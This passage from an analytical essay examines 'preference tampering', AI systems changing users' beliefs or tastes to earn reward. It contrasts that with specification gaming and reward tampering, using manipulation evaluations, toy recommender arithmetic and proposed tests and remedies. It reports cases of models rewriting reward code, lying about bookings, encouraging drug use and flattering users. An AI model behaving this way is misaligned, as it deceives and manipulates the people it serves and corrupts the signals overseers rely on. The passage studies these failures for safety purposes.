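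Other areas of law have similar problems with proof. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence because deception is hard to prove. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, which makes little sense if a system wrote it for one person at one moment. A company that gives every user a different experience may not be able to reconstruct what it showed them. Manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent.

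### Developers' thresholds and rules

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when people talk to it in certain high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

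The framework classes manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model's abilities to cause harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does the same and treats loss of control separately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks, as a capability with both good and bad uses. Preference tampering doesn't fit this category, because it can happen without anyone misusing the system.

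OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it from the list of tracked capabilities in April 2025. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT are labelled, appear separately from the answers and don't influence them, while Anthropic says that Claude will carry no advertising and that advertisers won't influence its replies. These advertising rules prevent third parties from buying influence over users, but don't address ways of influencing users that a model might learn from their approval.

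Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests against its threshold. In the main test, 421 people in the UK talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Another 189 people read cards of common arguments instead. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results weren't close to the level that would trigger further review.

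For the next model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports odds ratios of up to 3.6 for changes in belief. If 20 percent of people changed their beliefs after reading the cards, for example, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent did so after talking to the model. Google DeepMind again found the model to be below the alert threshold. The model card doesn't give the threshold's value, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

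A second test counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, including when it was only supposed to help simulated users reach a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without an instruction to persuade. This unprompted use is more relevant to preference tampering than the main test's results are, because a system that tampers with preferences does so without being instructed to. Google DeepMind says it will keep monitoring this tendency, but it bases its decision about the threshold mainly on how effectively the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

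### Manipulative techniques and their effects

A larger Google DeepMind study found that a model that uses more manipulative techniques is not necessarily more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. A third read one-sided cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction.

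For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their views with what they believed was their own money, for example by investing part of their bonus or donating it to a campaign.

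Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It detected at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model had instructions to use them and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. Yet in the policy experiments, the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The instructions did, however, strengthen people's existing views about investments and lead more people to change sides about supplements.

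Some techniques may backfire. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while disparaging an opposing group was associated with more change. These are correlations, and the model might have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

The study measures how a model tries to influence people separately from whether it succeeds, while a single score would mix the two. But its measure of success includes honest persuasion. The model often did about as well without instructions to manipulate, so much of the influence may have come from ordinary arguments. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after one conversation, and they used invented funds and supplements because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

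The model's success also varied widely. It was highest on investments and lowest on supplements, and people in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the settings and places where people will use it. Testing only British participants on public policy, for instance, would reveal little about the model's effect on Indian investors.

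### Public benchmarks

Most public benchmarks measure what a model writes, without involving people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether recent models would, when asked, try to persuade someone of harmful views, such as support for radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any trick to get around its safety training. This is compatible with Gemini's result on Google DeepMind's threshold, because a model can be willing to persuade people without being unusually good at it.

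Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list several other benchmarks. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. DarkBench looks for manipulative design patterns in a model's replies, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. MACHIAVELLI uses text-based games to measure how far a model will deceive or manipulate characters for a higher reward, so it comes closest to testing an incentive. But the characters are fictional, and a model can win a character over without changing its preferences.

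| Test | What the model has to do | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's main test | Persuade people, with manipulative techniques available | Capability when instructed |
| Google DeepMind's count of techniques | Help someone decide, or persuade them | Propensity, both unprompted and instructed |
| Kowal and colleagues | Argue for a harmful view | Willingness to comply |
| PersuSafety | Carry out an unethical persuasion task | Willingness to comply |
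| DarkBench | Respond to users, with no instruction to manipulate | Unprompted propensity |
| MACHIAVELLI | Earn reward in a text-based game | Propensity when manipulation pays |

None of these tests follows people over time. A model could pass all of them and still make its users a little easier to please each week, without using a recognisable technique in any single reply. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of companion chatbots shows that developers could check for such changes before releasing a model, by surveying people at the start and again some weeks after they stop using it.

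## What the cases share and how to tell the two failures apart

Surveying users before and after a trial can show that they changed, but not whether the system gained anything by changing them. To find that out, we have to examine what the system was rewarded for, what it changed to get that reward, and whether the result is wrong by a fixed standard.

| Case | What the system optimised | What it changed | Does a fixed standard show the result to be wrong? | Would a better reward cure it? | Evidence |
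|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that flipped a Lego brick | Height of the brick's underside | The brick's position | Yes, the bricks aren't stacked | Yes | Learned policy in a simulator |
| Gridworld agent with parameter tiles | Rocks and diamonds, weighted by the parameters | The parameters | Yes, diamonds are always worth +1 | No, the agent could alter the new reward too | Incentive |
| Language model with access to its reward code | Reward on its training tasks | The code | Yes | No, for the same reason | Learned behaviour in 0.14% of trials |
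| Chatbot that lied about bookings | Simulated users' ratings | Users' beliefs | Yes, there is no booking | Yes, if it checks the booking system | Learned policy, simulated users |
| Chatbot that encouraged drug use | Simulated users' ratings | Nothing, these users already wanted encouragement | Yes, the advice is dangerous | Yes, if it discounts such ratings | Learned policy, simulated users |
| Withdrawn GPT-4o update | Several signals, including thumbs up | Unknown | Yes, it broke OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably | Learned behaviour in a released model |
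| News recommender with five simulated readers | Clicks over 30 recommendations | Readers' interests | Only after someone decides which interests count | Not if the reward still depends on later interests | Learned policy, simulated readers |
| X's feed algorithm | Predicted reactions to posts | Whom people follow, and some political views | Only after someone decides which views count | Unknown | Change in real people |
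| Warm companion chatbots | Nothing, researchers set the warmth | The wish for AI companionship | Only after someone decides which wishes count | Doesn't apply | Change in real people |

Recommenders have learned to change simulated users because doing so increases the recommenders' reward, and feeds and chatbots have changed real people in experiments. Nobody has yet shown both in the same system.

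### Three ways to classify preference tampering

On the broadest view, preference tampering is a kind of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges of solving specification gaming, and *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) calls reward tampering an advanced form of specification gaming. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes addictive user interfaces among its examples of reward hacking. The best reason for this view is that a platform that wants to serve its readers well uses clicks only as a stand-in for that goal. The recommender gets more clicks in ways that harm readers, much as the robot arm raised the brick's underside without stacking it. The same training can produce either failure, and developers may not know in advance which they will get.

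However, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and says that better reward models can in principle solve gaming. That claim doesn't fit the case of the invented reader, because outrage articles still scored highest after the developers improved the scoring.

The second view is that preference tampering is reward tampering, because the person is part of the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as tampering with the reward process by systems already in use, if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content. A user's standards determine the score just as the gridworld's parameter tiles do, so it makes sense to protect both.

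The third view treats preference tampering as a separate failure. Evans and Kasirzadeh call it "transition tampering" because the person, who is part of the environment, changes while a click is still worth one point. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) makes a similar argument about people who gradually lose control of their future, which can happen without the AI system hacking anything because the change takes place in the user. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, there may be no finished set of preferences for the designer to specify.

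### One reader, two boundaries

The invented reader shows that the first two views can describe the same events. Thirty outrage articles bring 18 clicks but only 3 satisfied readings by her original taste. On the broad view, clicks are the proxy reward and her original taste supplies the true reward, so the proxy exceeds the true reward by 15. On the second view, her taste is a parameter of the reward function. An outrage article earns 0.1 under the intended setting and 0.7 after the recommender has changed it, and the total is again 15 too high. The two views differ only in whether the reward process includes just the clicks or the reader as well.

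The second boundary does separate cases that the gap alone can't. Thirty misleading headlines bring 15 clicks and no satisfied readings, so their gap is 15, the same as for the outrage articles. But under the second boundary, only the outrage articles involve tampering, because the headlines don't change her taste.

Both views judge the result by her original taste. By her final taste, 30 outrage articles are worth 30 × 0.7 = 21 and 30 cookery articles are worth 9, so showing outrage was the right choice. Only the third view explains why the reader may sincerely deny that anything went wrong, and why complete records of her clicks and tastes wouldn't settle whether she is right.

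One could object that the designer only has to include the reader's taste in the state and write a single reward function that covers every taste she might have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves that this is always possible once someone has chosen how to score a whole course of events. The state then records everything that has happened, and the agent receives the chosen score as a single reward at the end. Showing outrage is ordinary specification gaming if that score uses her original taste, but a success if it uses her final taste. The third view is therefore compatible with the other two, but it makes explicit the choice of how to score, which they assume has already been made.

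### Freezing preferences and retraining

Whatever developers call the behaviour, it helps them to know what would make it stop. The most direct test, from Evans and Kasirzadeh, compares the system with a version retrained in an environment where its actions can't change anyone's preferences.

If the developers held the invented reader's taste fixed, a retrained recommender would show her misleading headlines instead of outrage articles, so its original policy depended on changing her taste. In a run of only ten recommendations, misleading headlines bring 5 clicks and outrage articles bring 4. Showing her the headlines in that run is specification gaming, because a recommender would do so whether or not her taste could change.

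The test requires many training runs and either a simulator or a model learned from data, in which the developer can hold preferences fixed. Developers can't do this with real people, so the result is only as reliable as the model of how people's preferences change.

Freezing the wrong things can also mislead the developer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that methods for learning preferences also pick up temporary states, such as boredom. If the simulator freezes boredom along with taste, a recommender that had learned to vary its articles will behave differently after retraining, and the developer may mistake the change for a sign of tampering. If the simulator freezes too little, the system may keep influencing people through whatever can still change, as with the game player who learned to use a mace.

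Outsiders can't run this test. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that auditors can't rerun a platform's algorithm with different inputs and see only what actual accounts receive. The paper's alternative is to keep an account's behaviour fixed while varying what the platform can see about the user, such as a declared age. A similar comparison revealed the chatbot that gave worse advice to a gullible restaurant owner than to an independent one. Such comparisons can show that a system treats people differently, but not that it gains by changing them. The chatbot experiment couldn't test for that gain because its users had fixed preferences.

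### Repairing the score

A second test is to improve the proxy and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, that suggests the problem isn't a flaw in the measurement. In the example of the invented reader, improving the proxy stops the misleading headlines but not the outrage articles.

The developer needs a measure that is closer to the real goal, and ideally some way to check how much closer. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) solves this by building a known gap between proxy and true reward into a toy world, so it can measure exactly how far a remedy closes that gap. Developers of real recommenders don't know the size of the gap, so a behaviour that survives a repair may be exploiting a second flaw. The result of a repair can also be ambiguous, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbot switched from lying about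 bookings to talking users out of them.

A short test can be falsely reassuring. Under the repaired score, outrage overtakes cookery only at the eighth recommendation, so developers who tested runs of seven would see no outrage articles.

The repaired score must also still depend on the person's later reactions. Suppose the developers reward only what would have satisfied her original taste. Outrage disappears, but this doesn't show that the problem was poor measurement, because the developers have removed the reward for changing her and decided which taste counts.

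### Scoring by different preferences

The third test scores the same outcome by the preferences people had before, the preferences they have afterwards, and those they would have had without the system. Somebody has to choose which preferences to use only when the three verdicts differ, because a change in preferences then affects the result.

| Standard | 30 cookery articles | 30 misleading headlines | 30 outrage articles |
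|---|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Her taste after the outrage articles | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Her taste with a random feed that changes it halfway | 9 | 0 | 12 |

The headlines fail by every standard, while the outrage articles fail only by the reader's original taste. They pass by her later taste and by the taste she develops with a random feed, because that feed also contains outrage articles.

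This test needs a comparison group and dated records of what people want, and platforms often lack both. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audits a news recommender by comparing readers' stated preferences with what it showed them and what they clicked. The category that readers clicked most was among their stated preferences about 77 percent of the time. But the audit had only readers' current profiles, not their edit history. A reader whose clicks match her profile may have had the same interests all along, or may have updated her profile after the feed changed her interests.

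Where records are missing, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests learning how a changed person would judge things from other people who already have similar preferences. For example, the developers could survey people who already enjoy outrage articles. This assumes that longtime fans and recent converts make the same judgments, which is doubtful if the converts remember what they used to read.

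Asking people what they want can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as chances of survival instead of chances of death, although the probabilities were the same. A survey about cooking might make the reader think of herself as a keen cook. Researchers could check for this by leaving some participants out of the first survey and comparing their later answers with everyone else's.

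Records of behaviour alone won't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) represents a person as a reward function plus a way of acting on it, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone buys running shoes after seeing an advertisement. Her purchase fits both the assumption that she never valued running, in which case the advertisement overrode her preferences, and the assumption that she did, in which case it informed her.

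Even a clear disagreement between earlier and later preferences doesn't show that the system profited from the change. People's tastes also change for reasons of their own, so this test has to accompany the retraining test. Together, the three tests separate the main types of failure:

| Behaviour | If preferences are frozen | If the score improves | Earlier and later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
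| Showing misleading headlines | Continues | Stops | Agree that it is bad |
| Rewriting the reward's code | Continues | Continues | Agree that it is bad |
| Showing outrage to create a taste for it | Stops | Continues | Disagree |

### Flattery and other mixed cases

Flattery can both exploit a taste and strengthen it. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to honest replies with probability 0.5 and to flattering ones with probability 0.6. After five flattering replies she grows used to them, and the probability for flattering replies rises to 0.8. On average, ten honest replies earn 5 thumbs up, and ten flattering ones earn 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. If her taste had stayed the same, the flattering replies would have earned 6. Of the two extra thumbs up that flattery earns, one comes from the taste she already had and the other from strengthening it.

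The retraining test would miss this, because flattery earns the chatbot the most reward even if her taste is frozen. But if she approved of honest replies with probability 0.65, they would earn 6.5. Flattery would then be worthwhile only because it changes her taste, and the test would detect tampering. Developers should therefore measure how much reward comes from changing the user's preferences, as well as check whether the retrained policy differs.

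This kind of strengthening is plausible in real people. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A user who can't decide whether to leave her job may be easier to change this way than one who has made up her mind. The experiments with sycophantic chatbots didn't measure whether users' taste for flattery grew, so we don't know how large the effect is.

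False beliefs can also look like new preferences, as with the transplant patient whose chatbot played down the risk of skipping a dose. One way to check is to tell her the actual risk and ask her again. If she returns to her original choice, the chatbot mainly changed her beliefs. If she doesn't, her preferences may have changed, although people sometimes stick to a decision simply because they have made it.

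A model can also distort the record of people's preferences without changing anyone's mind. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a language model that produces good answers that frequently mention "AI" and, equally often, poor answers that don't. Raters rightly prefer the good answers. But their choices don't include reasons, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward mentions of "AI" as well as quality, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model mention "AI" more often. The paper calls this tampering because the language model's own answers shape the data used to train it. By the tests above, it behaves more like specification gaming, because it would continue if the raters' preferences were frozen, and data that separated quality from mentions of "AI" should stop it.

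### Matching remedies to causes

Each remedy addresses a particular cause and leaves others in place:

| Cause | Remedies | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the wrong thing | Better rewards, checks on outcomes, delayed ratings | Incentives to tamper |
| The system can reach the reward's code or files | Restricted access, planning with the current reward function | A person's preferences, which nobody can lock away |
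| The system can steer the feedback it learns from | Uninfluenceable learning, counterfactual agents | Mistaken assumptions about what the feedback means |
| Changing people pays off later | Myopic training, MONA, context swapping for outer loops | Influence that pays at once |
| Reward depends on preferences the system can change | Path-specific objectives, rewards predicted from original preferences | Side effects, and variables the designer forgot to protect |
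| People's preferences change, with or without an incentive | Forecasts with penalties, limits on influence | The choice of baseline |
| Earlier and later preferences conflict | ParetoUD, or an explicit choice of whose preferences count | Frequent inaction, or disagreement about the choice |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs against tampering still leave the problem of specifying a good reward. The invented reader shows why developers may need to solve both problems at once. This table gives the most rewarding policy over 30 recommendations under four possible rewards:

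| | Reward for clicks | Reward for satisfied reading |
|---|---|---|
| From her actual reactions | Outrage (18) | Outrage (18) |
| Predicted from her original taste | Misleading headlines (15) | Cookery (9) |

Only a reward that both improves the score and removes the incentive to influence her leads to cookery, and it does so by favoring her original taste.
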